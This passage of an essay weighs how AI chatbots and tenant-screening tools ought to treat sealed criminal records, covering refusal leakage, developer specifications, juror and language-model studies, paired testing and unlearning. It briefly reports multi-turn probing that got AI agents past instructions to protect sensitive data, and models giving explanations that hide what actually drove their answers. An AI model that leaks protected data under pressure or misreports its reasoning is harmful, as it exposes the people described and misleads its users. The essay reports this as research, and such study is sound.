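The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* rightly points out that the Pennsylvania analysis covers only part of an early version of the law. The sealings also coincided with the pandemic. But Maryland's rule, which covers convictions, produced the same result. The campaign also funded part of the research, so the finding is hard to dismiss as the work of opponents. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) still presents better employment as a benefit of these laws, but the best studies don't support this for the average person.

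Agan and colleagues suspect that a record does its damage early, by creating gaps in someone's work history that still deter employers after the record is gone. Even sealing after about 18 months seems to come too late. The one exception they found was work through online platforms such as ride-hailing apps, which check applicants' records but generally not their employment histories. This work rose by 0.4 percentage points when records dropped off background checks, from a base of only 0.3%.

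By 2026, a chatbot's silence about Ms R.'s record may do little for her career. It could help more when she looks for a flat, if the landlord automatically refuses people with convictions, though the tax data don't cover housing. Hustedt and colleagues also cite interviews in which people described psychological benefits from clearing their records, including support for a new identity. The case for holding back should therefore rest more on fairness and housing than on better job prospects.

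### What happens when employers cannot see records

Hiding records can hurt people who have none. Agan and Starr sent applications before and after "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions on the first application form. At companies that removed the question, white applicants went from receiving 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants to receiving 43% more. The change helped white applicants with records and hurt black applicants without them. According to J-PAL, employers guessed who had a record from the applicant's race, and greatly overestimated the difference in conviction rates.

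Whether ban-the-box laws reduce employment is less certain. Doleac and Hansen (2016), in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, estimated that the laws lowered the employment rate of young, low-skilled black men by 3.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in how the earlier work coded the laws. After the corrections, one national survey still shows a similar effect, but a much larger one shows none that is detectable.

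The danger is greatest if an AI assistant refuses every question about criminal history. A landlord who learns nothing may guess who has a record and reject applicants with distinctively black names. Withholding only old, minor convictions carries less of this risk, because a landlord can still order a formal check, and a clean result would count in any applicant's favour. Nobody has tested whether chatbots have these effects.

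### The case for answering

The landlord has money at stake, and the conviction is true. An assistant that holds back true facts to benefit third parties also becomes harder to trust, since its users can't tell what else it is leaving out. This landlord loses little, because Virginia does not let landlords require the information. The worry about trust is more serious, and how well the assistant can address it depends on how openly it describes what it leaves out.

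Safety is a better reason to answer. According to Brookings, most clean-slate laws exclude sex crimes, felony domestic violence, human trafficking and child abuse. Schools and some other employers can often run official checks that reveal more than the public can see, but a parent hiring a babysitter may not be able to. Laws also differ in what they exclude, so a developer that followed every clearing order would repeat the mistakes of the loosest statute. The developer should make its own exception for serious violence and for sexual offences against children. It would have to base that exception on what the person did rather than the name of the offence. Otherwise it would expose men whose old British convictions for consensual gay sex are on file as sexual offences.

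Historians and journalists need old cases too, and a reporter investigating a court or a police force may need hundreds of obscure ones. Tunick accepts that reports of notorious crimes can educate people and that news of current crimes can help them protect themselves, but sees little purpose in drawing attention to an obscure crime after the punishment is over. That view doesn't account for such investigations. Still, the reporter usually starts from the institution, and an assistant can often describe how it treated shoplifters in 2016 without naming Ms R. The few projects that do need names would have to use newspaper archives.

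Governments can also abuse the power to clear records, for example by erasing the convictions of political allies or of soldiers who killed protesters. An assistant that obeyed every clearing order would help to hide these crimes from all its users. One safeguard is to give more weight to laws that clear a whole category of records on fixed conditions than to orders that benefit a named person. Virginia's law, for example, treats Ms R. like anyone else who was convicted of the same offence and has gone seven years without another conviction. But a government can write an amnesty in general terms that mostly benefits its own officials, so a developer also needs an exception for crimes committed in public office.

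Finally, a record cleared in one place may be open in another. Suppose a landlord in a state with no clean-slate law asks about Ms R. If the assistant follows the landlord's law, her protection depends on where the question comes from. If it always follows the strictest law that could apply, any government can hide a record worldwide. Following the law of the place of conviction works well for Ms R. but gives an abusive government control over the record of its own abuses. A developer can avoid choosing among these laws by having the assistant decide according to the kind of offence and the kind of person. A clearing order then counts as evidence that a community considers the matter closed, and its weight depends on how that community reached the decision.

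### Four cases

A developer that wants to hold back some cleared records and report others could draw the line by the seriousness of the offence, the person's public role, the age of the record or the user's purpose. European courts weigh similar factors. Ms R.'s case is one test of these rules, and three other invented cases are harder:

- A candidate for county treasurer has a sealed conviction from 2012 for writing bad cheques, and a voter asks about it.
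- A former minister took bribes in office. Two years after the conviction, a president from the same party granted a pardon and the state erased the record. A citizen asks what happened.
- A court convicted a man of murder in 1998 and overturned the conviction eleven years later, when new evidence showed that someone else was guilty. The state erased the record, and a prospective employer asks about him.

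| Rule | Ms R. | Candidate | Pardoned minister | Wrongly convicted man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back minor offences only | Hold back | Hold back | Report | Report |
| Hold back for private people only | Hold back | Report | Report | Hold back |
| Hold back after seven years | Hold back | Hold back | Report for now | Hold back |
| Hold back when the user is deciding on a job or a home | Hold back | Report | Report | Hold back |

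Ms R. is the easy case because every rule protects her. The age rule gives a bad result in the minister's case, because it would hide the bribes after another five years. The seriousness rule treats the wrongly convicted man worst, because he was convicted of murder, a serious offence, even though he didn't commit it.

The rules about public role and purpose give the same answers here, but purpose is much harder to apply. A landlord can claim to be a historian, and a general chatbot has no good way to check. The developer knows what product it is selling, so it can reasonably hold back more in a tenant-screening tool than in a tool for newsrooms. For a general chatbot, the public role of the person in the record is a better guide, combined with limits for private people based on the record's age and seriousness. This is close to the general rule a developer might adopt anyway because it has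 no list of cleared records.

Public role is also hard to use as a test. The candidate's bad cheques are obviously relevant to a treasurer's job, but a teenage shoplifting conviction would be much less relevant. Voters should decide which offences matter to them, so the assistant should report what the press has lawfully published about a candidate for a significant office, including the date and the fact that the record was sealed. Someone who stood once for a school board and lost should get most of their privacy back after a few years.

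The pardon is itself a reason to report the minister's bribes, because voters can't judge the president's decision without knowing what the president forgave. The assistant should mention the pardon in its answer, and the erasure should make no difference to whether it reports the crime.

The wrongly convicted man may have campaigned for years to have his innocence known, and the public has a strong interest in how the court got it wrong. But he may also be tired of explaining a murder he did not commit every time he applies for a job. An assistant should not raise the case when an employer asks a general question about him. If the employer asks about the murder directly, silence could leave the employer believing he is guilty, so the assistant should say at once that the court overturned the conviction because he was innocent.

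## What should an AI system say when asked about a cleared record?

Suppose a Virginia landlord asks a general chatbot in December 2026, "Does Ms R. have a criminal record?" The system has either memorised the conviction or just read one of the twelve pages. It could state the conviction, state it and add that Virginia has sealed the record, decline to confirm or deny a record, or say that she has no record.

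| Answer | Honesty | Protection for Ms R. | Use to the landlord | Harm if the system is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the conviction | True, but leaves out the sealing | None | Supplies a fact the landlord may not require from her | Pins a crime on the wrong person |
| State it with its legal status | The fullest account | None, and it reveals the sealing too | Shows that the state considers the matter closed | The same, and the legal status may be wrong as well |
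| Decline | Honest, if the system gives its real reason | Good, but only if it declines for everyone | Little, apart from directions to a formal check | Small for her; the landlord may miss a serious open record |
| Say there is none | False, as most people would understand it | Good until the landlord finds the articles | Harmful if the landlord relies on it | May vouch for someone with a serious open record |

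When asked about a candidate for office or a pardoned minister, an AI system should report the cleared record along with its legal status, because the public has good reason to know about that person's past. Doing the same for Ms R. wouldn't protect her, because the landlord would still learn about the shoplifting. The system is also unlikely to have the legal status of her record, since the order that names her is sealed.

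### Why the system should not say "no"

The best argument for an AI system denying the conviction is that the law already lets some people do so, but Virginia limits this to particular people, such as Ms R. and the police, and excludes even court clerks. Britain's 1974 Act protects a former manager who leaves a spent conviction out of a reference, but it doesn't change the fact that the conviction happened.

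Ms R. also needs to be able to deny her record. If she declines to answer a landlord's question, the landlord will probably assume she has one, because applicants without one say no, and she can't persuade them all to decline too. A chatbot can decline to answer such questions about everyone, which protects her without saying anything false.

One could reply that "no" isn't a lie if both sides come to understand it as "nothing you are entitled to consider". Screening reports arguably work like this already. The customer pays for the records that the firm may lawfully include, so "no reportable records" is accurate even when a sealed one exists. A screening product built on a language model could use the same phrase. But users of a general chatbot have no such understanding, and the landlord would take "no" to mean that the system had looked and found nothing. "I couldn't find anything about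 that" is false for the same reason if the system has just read the articles.

Denying that a cleared record exists would at least be a lie told out of kindness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that white lies are not OK but that "sometimes you have to do them anyway". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, rules out even white lies. An ordinary white lie does the listener little harm, but this one would mislead someone deciding on a tenancy. It would also make the system's other denials less believable, including those about people who have never been in court.

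### What a refusal gives away

Declining protects Ms R. only if the system also declines for people with nothing to hide. Suppose that 10% of the people users ask about have a cleared record, and that the system refuses to answer for 95% of them. It also refuses for 2% of everyone else, perhaps because it has confused them with somebody. These figures are only for illustration. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a refusal concerns someone with a cleared record:

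$$P(\text{cleared} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.113} \approx 0.84.$$

In a group of 1,000 people, the system refuses to answer for 95 of the 100 with cleared records and 18 of the other 900. A landlord who gets one of these 113 refusals can therefore raise the estimated chance that the applicant has a cleared record from 10% to about 84%. The landlord doesn't learn what the offence was and may imagine something worse than shoplifting. The 18 people without a cleared record come under the same suspicion. Of the 887 people for whom the system does answer, only five have a cleared record, so an answer is strong evidence that the applicant doesn't have one.

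A system that refused more accurately would reveal more about who has a cleared record. If it never refused by mistake, every refusal would identify someone with a cleared record. The size of the leak depends on how often the system refuses questions about people with cleared records compared with other people, and it shrinks slowly as refusals about other people become more frequent.

| Refusal rate for people without a cleared record | Chance that a refusal concerns someone with one |
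|---|---|
| 2% | 84% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 95% | 10% |

In the last row, the system treats both groups alike, so the landlord learns nothing from a refusal. The same is true if the system refuses questions about every private individual.

The refusals must also sound alike, and they must still conceal the record when the user starts guessing. OpenAI discusses a similar problem, in which a model has a secret instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model can safely refuse, because it would refuse whatever they contained. But if the user quotes the opening words of the instruction and asks whether the model recognises them, a refusal gives the secret away, because the model would have answered a wrong guess. A landlord could likewise ask whether Ms R. has a conviction for fraud, then burglary, then shoplifting, and see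 which question the system won't answer.

Deciding who counts as a private individual can bring back the leak. Ms R. may be online mainly because of the twelve crime reports. If a system treated those reports as evidence that she is a public figure, it would disclose her conviction but refuse to discuss a neighbour whom no newspaper has mentioned. It therefore has to ignore crime reports when it judges how public an ordinary person is. An exception for serious violence leaks less, because a refusal would suggest that the system had found no conviction for serious violence but would reveal nothing about minor convictions.

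A uniform rule has serious drawbacks, though. In the group of 1,000, the system would decline to answer questions about 900 people who have no cleared record. Some of them have open convictions that a landlord may lawfully consider. Others have no convictions and would have benefited from a clear "no", although a chatbot's failure to find an article is less reliable than a proper check. Landlords who get no information may also guess based on race, as employers did after ban-the-box laws.

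Directing the landlord to a formal check would reduce some of these drawbacks. The system should also say that it gives the same refusal about everyone, because a landlord who doesn't know this may take the refusal as a sign that a record exists, even though it doesn't make one any more likely. It could say: "I don't report whether private individuals have minor criminal records, whatever the answer would be. A registered screening firm can tell you what Virginia law allows you to consider."

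### What developers have published

OpenAI's 2025 document contains a privacy rule that neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models can override. It requires a model to refuse to give out people's private or sensitive details, even when anyone could find them on the web, so the twelve articles don't justify disclosing the conviction. For public figures, the model may give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

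What counts as private depends partly on context. A model should give out the phone number of a mayor's office, for instance, but not the mayor's personal number. The examples under the rule are about contact details, Social Security numbers and credit cards, and neither they nor the rule itself mentions criminal history or cleared records. The natural reading is that a private person's old conviction is sensitive, but a model could also treat it as public information because criminal courts sit in public.

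The honesty rule in the same document partly conflicts with the privacy rule, because it treats deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie by omission. It also ranks a good answer first, then a refusal, then a lie by omission, and then an outright lie. If the privacy rule prevents a good answer, an open refusal is better than "I couldn't find anything", and both are better than "she has no record".

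OpenAI makes an exception for cases where a higher rule prevents the model from revealing something and the model can't give a straightforward answer. It should then respond as if it did not know. OpenAI's examples are dangerous technical information and confidential instructions. A developer might argue that the exception also covers Ms R.'s conviction, because the privacy rule has the same rank as the rules on those subjects. This seems a poor fit, because OpenAI describes these situations as very rare and usually caused by someone trying to trick the model, while a landlord's question about an applicant is routine.

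When local law requires a model to leave out something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, OpenAI also requires each response to state what type of information is missing and why. This is a sensible safeguard against hidden censorship, but it would do harm if a model applied it literally. If the model said it had omitted a sealed conviction under Virginia law, the landlord would learn exactly what the law was meant to conceal. A developer could avoid this by putting the same general notice on every answer about a private individual.

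OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a document reorganised around five values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One change is that the description of the highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. The 2025 wording is therefore probably still a fair guide to the company's position on someone like Ms R. It is a weaker guide to what its chatbots do, because OpenAI says its models in use do not yet fully follow the document, as KIberblick's German trade article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

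Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) rules out a few kinds of conduct altogether, but most of it describes factors that the company wants its model, Claude, to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments about what to do". Relying on judgment suits the question of whether a candidate's bad cheques matter to voters. It is riskier for Ms R., because if a model declines to mention her conviction after finding it and judging it minor, people could infer from its refusals that it had found something, however well it judged each case. But Anthropic also hopes that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule the company might write. A model that understood the refusal calculation could adopt a uniform rule without being given one.

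### What tests have measured

Neither Staufer and Morehouse's study of names nor Chen and colleagues' work on a profiling agent shows how often an ordinary chatbot would tell a landlord about an old conviction.

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) is more informative about what happens after a refusal. It tested AI agents that held sensitive data and had strict instructions to protect it. The test simulated realistic conversations over several turns, adjusting the questions to find a way past the instructions. It exposed leaks that defences built for a single question did not stop. These agents were protecting data they had been given for a task, which differs from recalling a news story or finding one on the web. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a polite first refusal would protect Ms R. from a landlord who keeps asking.

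### Who is asking

A general chatbot can't check who its users are, so it should give everyone the same answer about whether Ms R. has a record and adapt the rest of its help to the person asking.

An **employer**, like a landlord, needs directions to a formal check, and perhaps an explanation of which questions Virginia allows on an application form. Some employers, such as police forces, can see sealed records through official channels, and the chatbot can explain how those checks work without knowing what they would show.

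A journalist investigating a court can get help with nearly everything except the names of private people. A developer could offer more in a product for newsrooms it has verified, but OpenAI's 2025 rules leave little room for this because they classify sensitive personal data as restricted content, with no exception for informational or historical purposes. This seems too strict for a reporter checking whether a court convicted the wrong man, unless the model treats the case as a public matter based on the context.

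Most researchers want to know how many people a court convicted and what happened to them afterwards, and a chatbot can help with that without naming anyone. Virginia lets officials release sealed records for some research, and those records are a better source than a model's memory.

A **victim** usually knows about the crime already. If the shop manager describes catching Ms R. in 2016, the chatbot shouldn't deny or cast doubt on this account. It can discuss what the manager has told it without adding details from the articles. Someone hurt in a violent attack has a stronger claim to an answer, and an exception for serious violence would allow one. That person may be more worried about whether the attacker is free, and the authorities are a more reliable source for that than an old news report.

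Ms R. herself has the best claim to know what the system holds about her, but anyone can claim to be her, so the chatbot should send her to the developer's request procedure, where she can prove her identity. Only the state can tell her whether it has sealed her record. If she mentions the conviction herself, the chatbot can discuss it freely, explain when she may deny it, and warn her about the few settings where concealing it could lead to a perjury charge.

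The chatbot may then remember what she has said. OpenAI's new document covers how models should use earlier conversations, and Mowshowitz reports that this part includes an instruction not to give away private information. If Ms R. comes back a month later for help with a letter to a landlord, the chatbot should leave the conviction out unless she asks to include it.

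## Can an AI system disregard a record it has already seen?

An AI system can leave a conviction out of its answer and still let it affect a decision. Suppose a Virginia letting agency uses an AI tool to rank applicants for a flat, and Ms R.'s file contains a background report from September 2026, when her record was still open. In December the tool ranks her ninth out of ten and gives her short rental history as the reason. It doesn't mention her shoplifting conviction, so it follows any rule about what an AI system should say, but she might have ranked third if the conviction hadn't been in her file.

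In a *Stanford Law Review* article on jury instructions, Sklansky (2013) distinguishes forgetting a fact from not using it. People can't forget on command, but the law assumes that judges, at least, can set a fact aside while they decide. A language model can't forget text in its input either, since every word there can affect the words it produces. An instruction to ignore a conviction works if it makes the conviction's effect on the ranking small enough.

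### What the law says about using a cleared record

The main US law on background checks is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It regulates consumer reporting agencies, which sell reports on people for decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Section 607(b) requires them to use reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The Act also sets the seven-year limit on reporting charges without a conviction, which runs from the arrest and not from any later dismissal, according to the National Consumer Law Center's statement *CFPB Takes Aim at Misleading, Incomplete and Old Information in Background Check*. Federal law sets no such limit for convictions, so only the sealing order made it a problem for a screening firm to report Ms R.'s conviction.

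The accuracy duty doesn't mention sealed records, but in January 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, interpreted it to cover them. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024) said that an agency breaches the duty if it has no procedures to keep expunged or sealed records out of its reports. The CFPB also expected agencies to report how arrests and charges ended. It withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, but the statute hasn't changed, so Ms R. could still argue in court that a report showing a sealed conviction is inaccurate. She would no longer have the regulator's support, and the firm could reply that the conviction did happen.

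The FCRA mostly governs what goes into a report, but some state laws also restrict what an employer does with it. Illinois's Human Rights Act generally makes it a civil rights violation to refuse someone a job because of a sealed or expunged record, and California's Labor Code bars employers from using a sealed conviction as a factor in hiring. Britain has a similar rule for spent convictions, while Virginia's restriction concerns what applicants must disclose. An Illinois employer could break the law by relying on a ranking tool that marks people down for sealed records, even if nobody at the company noticed the record.

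Courts have not settled whether the FCRA covers AI hiring tools. On 20 January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They allege that the company compiles data from online sources such as social media profiles and sells employers rankings of candidates without giving the candidates a chance to correct mistakes. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, also relies on California laws about investigative reports and unfair competition. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the central claim is that the tool's "Match Score" is itself a consumer report.

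The case is now in federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it only makes software that lets employers analyse, for their own use, information that applicants provide. If the applicants win, companies that sell such tools would owe people like Ms R. the accuracy duty, which would matter most for a tool that had collected the twelve articles about her. If Eightfold wins, she would have to rely on the duties of the employer and of whoever supplied the background report. Neither result would control how much weight a tool gives a record already in the file.

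### Jurors and judges told to ignore evidence

Courts have long faced the same problem with jurors. A witness mentions that the defendant has an old conviction, and the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. Psychologists test these instructions on mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial and give a verdict. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, and an instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors seemed more likely to comply if the judge gave a reason.

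Sklansky thinks people have drawn too gloomy a conclusion from this research. He lists 33 studies, in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes made jurors pay more attention to the evidence. He also argues that design flaws in many studies and a preference for publishing striking results make instructions look less effective than they are. An imperfect instruction can still be useful if the remaining error is small compared with everything else that goes wrong in a trial.

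At least eight studies on Sklansky's list concern prior convictions. In six, the judge told jurors to use the conviction for one purpose only, usually to decide whether to believe the defendant's testimony, and the instruction failed or backfired every time. In the other two, the judge told jurors to disregard the conviction altogether. This instruction completely removed the effect of a conviction for a similar offence in Cornish and Sealy's study, but in Pickel's it worked only when the judge did not explain the legal reason. Eight studies with different designs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a letting agency should tell its tool to ignore a sealed conviction entirely. Telling it to consider the conviction only as evidence of honesty would probably be worse.

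The reason given for disregarding evidence may also matter. Mock jurors in another study on the list consistently ignored a wiretap when the judge called it unreliable, but less consistently when the judge said the police had obtained it illegally. Nobody can honestly tell a juror or a model that Ms R.'s conviction is unreliable, because it happened. The nearest honest reason is that it is weak evidence of what she would be like as a tenant.

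A more recent experiment shows how hard it is to measure whether jurors can disregard evidence. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) gave 624 people an invented murder trial over a bar fight and told some of them about the defendant's old conviction. Instructing people to disregard the conviction made no significant difference. But people who heard about it without any objection were no more likely to find the defendant guilty than people who never heard of it, so there was no effect for the instruction to remove. Adding four further measures, such as asking jurors to commit in advance to ignoring inadmissible evidence, somewhat reduced the rate of guilty verdicts, but that result only just passed a lenient statistical test.

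In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested 265 sitting American judges at training conferences. Each judge ruled on short invented cases. For each case, some judges saw information they were supposed to ignore, and a control group did not.

| Information to ignore | Control group | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant's old fraud convictions | $778,000 average award | $685,000 |
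| A settlement demand of $175,000 | $1,396,000 average award | $612,000 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million | $808,000 average award | $2,210,000 |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | 78-month sentence | 85.9 months on average |
| What a police search had found | 24% thought the search justified | 28%, no significant difference |

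For the convictions, sexual history and prosecutors' facts, the right-hand column covers only judges who had themselves refused to consider the information. The judges did ignore both the result of the search and a confession that police had obtained in breach of the suspect's right to a lawyer.

The scenario involving old convictions is the closest to Ms R.'s case. A mechanic had lost the use of an arm to a faulty machine, and the judges had to set damages for his pain and suffering. Some judges learned that the mechanic had swindled elderly people out of their savings, most recently fourteen years earlier. The 61 judges who excluded the convictions awarded 12% less on average than the control group, and their median award was 20% lower. Chance alone would produce a difference like this about seven or eight times in a hundred, so it is among the weaker results. The comparison may also understate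 the effect, because it leaves out the 12 judges who considered the convictions relevant and admitted them.

These experiments don't show whether the judges were unable or unwilling to ignore the information. Dietvorst and Uri (2019) argue in *Intentionally Biased* that people often keep using such information on purpose, because they think they should. A judge may reasonably believe that a swindler is more likely to exaggerate an injury. A letting agent who has read that Ms R. was convicted of a crime of dishonesty could reason in the same way.

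### Language models told to ignore information

The most detailed test of such an instruction on language models comes from a different task, grading. Companies often use one model to grade another's work, and the grader may see the score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its previous score. The researchers chose that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it was no guide to quality.

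Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the note was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

The researchers then told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, that the note must not influence its judgment. On one summarising task, the note lowered the model's grades by 0.43 points without this warning and by 0.46 points with it. The warning did stop the size of the earlier score from mattering, so a 1 now lowered grades about as much as a 3.9. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step before grading increased the drop to 0.63 points.

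The warning worked better when Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 marketing messages into three categories. Without the warning, attaching a wrong label from a supposed earlier check lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was attached. Although the average didn't change, the label still changed some individual decisions. With the warning, GPT-4.1 switched to the label's wrong category for 7 of the 163 messages it had sorted correctly when no label was attached, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning.

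*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews other studies that found similar effects. Models that audit computer code miss more faults after reading a false assurance that the code is safe, and telling them to be careful doesn't reliably help. AI agents often accept corrupted results from their software tools. But models grading answers often ignore a wrong answer key, so the effect depends on the task and on how the information appears. In the paper's own experiments, on documents that may be out of date, models caught fewer problems when a line truthfully stated that no replacement was on record. A background report with no note of sealing might mislead a tenant-screening tool in a similar way.

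*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors and found that their early impressions tended to persist. This finding is a reason to give a model the instruction to disregard a record before it sees the record, though the study did not measure whether an instruction to disregard evidence could undo those impressions.

A model may treat a conviction differently from an earlier grade, because a conviction is a fact about the applicant and a grade is someone else's opinion. No published experiment seems to have tested how language models use criminal records in hiring or letting. Research on AI in hiring has concentrated on race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared pairs of CVs that were identical except for the candidate's name, and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models and varied with the wording of the prompt.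 A letting agency should therefore not assume that a result for last year's model holds for this year's, or that a supplier's test applies to the agency's own instructions.

Asking the tool to explain its ranking doesn't establish whether the conviction affected the result. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option for new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. The ranking tool's remark about a short rental history could similarly omit the conviction's influence, or it could be accurate, and the text alone doesn't show which.

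### The paired test

A better method is to give the tool the same file twice, once with the record and once without, and compare the decisions. Wistrich and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with judges, but they needed separate groups because a judge who has read about a conviction can't then decide the case as if it were new. A model can start afresh each time, so each file can serve as its own control.

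Suppose an agency runs 500 files through its tool in both versions, with an instruction to ignore any sealed record.

| | Accepts with the record | Rejects with the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts without the record** | 260 | 40 |
| **Rejects without the record** | 15 | 185 |

The tool accepts 300 applicants (60%) without the record and 275 (55%) with it. Despite the instruction to disregard it, the record lowers the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, a loss of one in twelve acceptances.

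The 445 files with the same result both times don't show which way the record pushes. That information comes from the 55 that changed, of which 40 went against the applicant and 15 in favour. If the record made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin, and the expected split would be about 27 to 28. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

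$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-15)^2}{40+15} = \frac{625}{55} \approx 11.4.$$

A value this large would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such tests, so the agency can be fairly confident that its tool is still using the record.

The 15 changes in favour of applicants may be random variation rather than a sign that a conviction helps, because models often give slightly different answers to the same question and borderline applicants can move either way. Running the version without the record twice would show how many decisions change by chance. The agency should also test a harmless extra entry of the same length, such as a note about a parking permit, because a longer file might alter some decisions whatever it contains. Kapetanovic and colleagues had no such control, so they couldn't tell how much of the drop in grades came from the earlier score and how much from the rest of the note.

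A third version of each file, with the record but without the instruction, would show whether the record affects the tool's output when the tool isn't told to disregard it. If old shoplifting convictions have no effect anyway, a good result doesn't show how well the instruction would work for a record that does. Sandberg and colleagues' experiment ran into this problem.

Counting decisions can miss smaller effects. If the tool scores applicants, a sealed conviction might lower each affected applicant's score by a few points without pushing many of them below the cut-off. That would still matter when ten people apply for one flat and the highest scorer gets it, so the agency should also compare scores and rankings. It can run these tests on invented files instead of collecting real records, though an outsider auditing many such tools would first need access to them.

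### Removing the record beforehand

A separate program can delete the record before the model sees the file, so that the model needs no instruction to ignore it. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes software that masks personal information in each CV and puts the rest into a standard format. Kapetanovic and colleagues also regard leaving out irrelevant information as the direct safeguard, since none of the instructions they tried worked everywhere. American courts do not rely on instructions for the most damaging evidence either. According to Sklansky, the Supreme Court has held that juries cannot be trusted to ignore a confession that a judge later rules inadmissible.

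| | Telling the model to ignore the record | Deleting it first |
|---|---|---|
| What must identify the record | The model, while it reads the file | A separate program or the screening firm |
| If identification fails | The record counts as usual | The record counts as usual |
| If identification succeeds | The record may still have some effect | The entry itself has no effect |
| Traces elsewhere in the file | Remain | Remain, unless the program deletes them too |

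Neither method works if the file doesn't show that the record is sealed, and background reports are often out of date. A letting agency could avoid this problem by adopting the same kind of general rule that suits a chatbot and deleting every minor conviction older than seven years, whether or not a court has sealed it.

A deletion, like a refusal, can reveal that the record existed, for example if the program leaves the words "criminal record removed" in its place. Every file should have the same layout, whether or not the program deleted anything. The program also needs to check reference letters and cover notes, where a former landlord may have mentioned the case.

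Gaps in employment are harder to deal with. Suppose Ms R. lost her job after her arrest and took eight months to find another. Her job history would still show the gap after the program had deleted the conviction. *BAD* (2023), a paper on bias in candidate screening, cites a report that older recruitment software excluded applicants with gaps spent caring for children. Agan and colleagues suspect that employment gaps still deter human employers after a record has disappeared.

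The paired test can separate the two effects if the agency adds versions of the file without the gap. Comparing files with neither the gap nor the conviction to files with only the gap shows how much the gap hurts an applicant. Comparing files with only the gap to files with both shows how much more the conviction hurts. Deleting the record can remove only the harm from the conviction. It would be wrong to invent a job to fill the eight months, but the program could cut every applicant's history to the last five years, which would drop a gap from 2016 without treating Ms R. differently from other applicants.

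The tool must also have no way to find the conviction again. If it can search the web, it may find the twelve articles, so the agency should switch search off for rankings. The model may also have memorised the conviction, so her name alone could bring it into the decision. Replacing each name with an applicant number would greatly reduce that risk, though an unusual combination of employer, town and dates might still identify her.

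## Can machine unlearning remove a record from a model?

A letting agency can replace Ms R.'s name with a number before it ranks her, but people ask a general chatbot about her by name. If the model has memorised her conviction, the developer would have to remove it from the weights. Training spreads the effect of each page across a great many weights, so nobody can find the right ones and delete them like a row in a database. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that effect.

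### What counts as unlearning

The forget set is the exact list of training examples whose effect the developer wants to remove, such as particular web pages about Ms R. The retrained reference is a model the developer trains from scratch, in the same way as the original, on all the other examples. Unlearning works if it makes the original model like the retrained reference.

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and "like" has to mean something about probabilities. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Large models can rarely meet that standard, so most research aims at approximate unlearning, which tolerates a small difference. One common version borrows its formula from differential privacy:

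$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta$$

- $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, and $\Theta_R$ is the retrained reference.
- $S$ is any set of possible models, for example all those that answer "shoplifting" when someone asks what Ms R. did. Both lines must hold for every such set.
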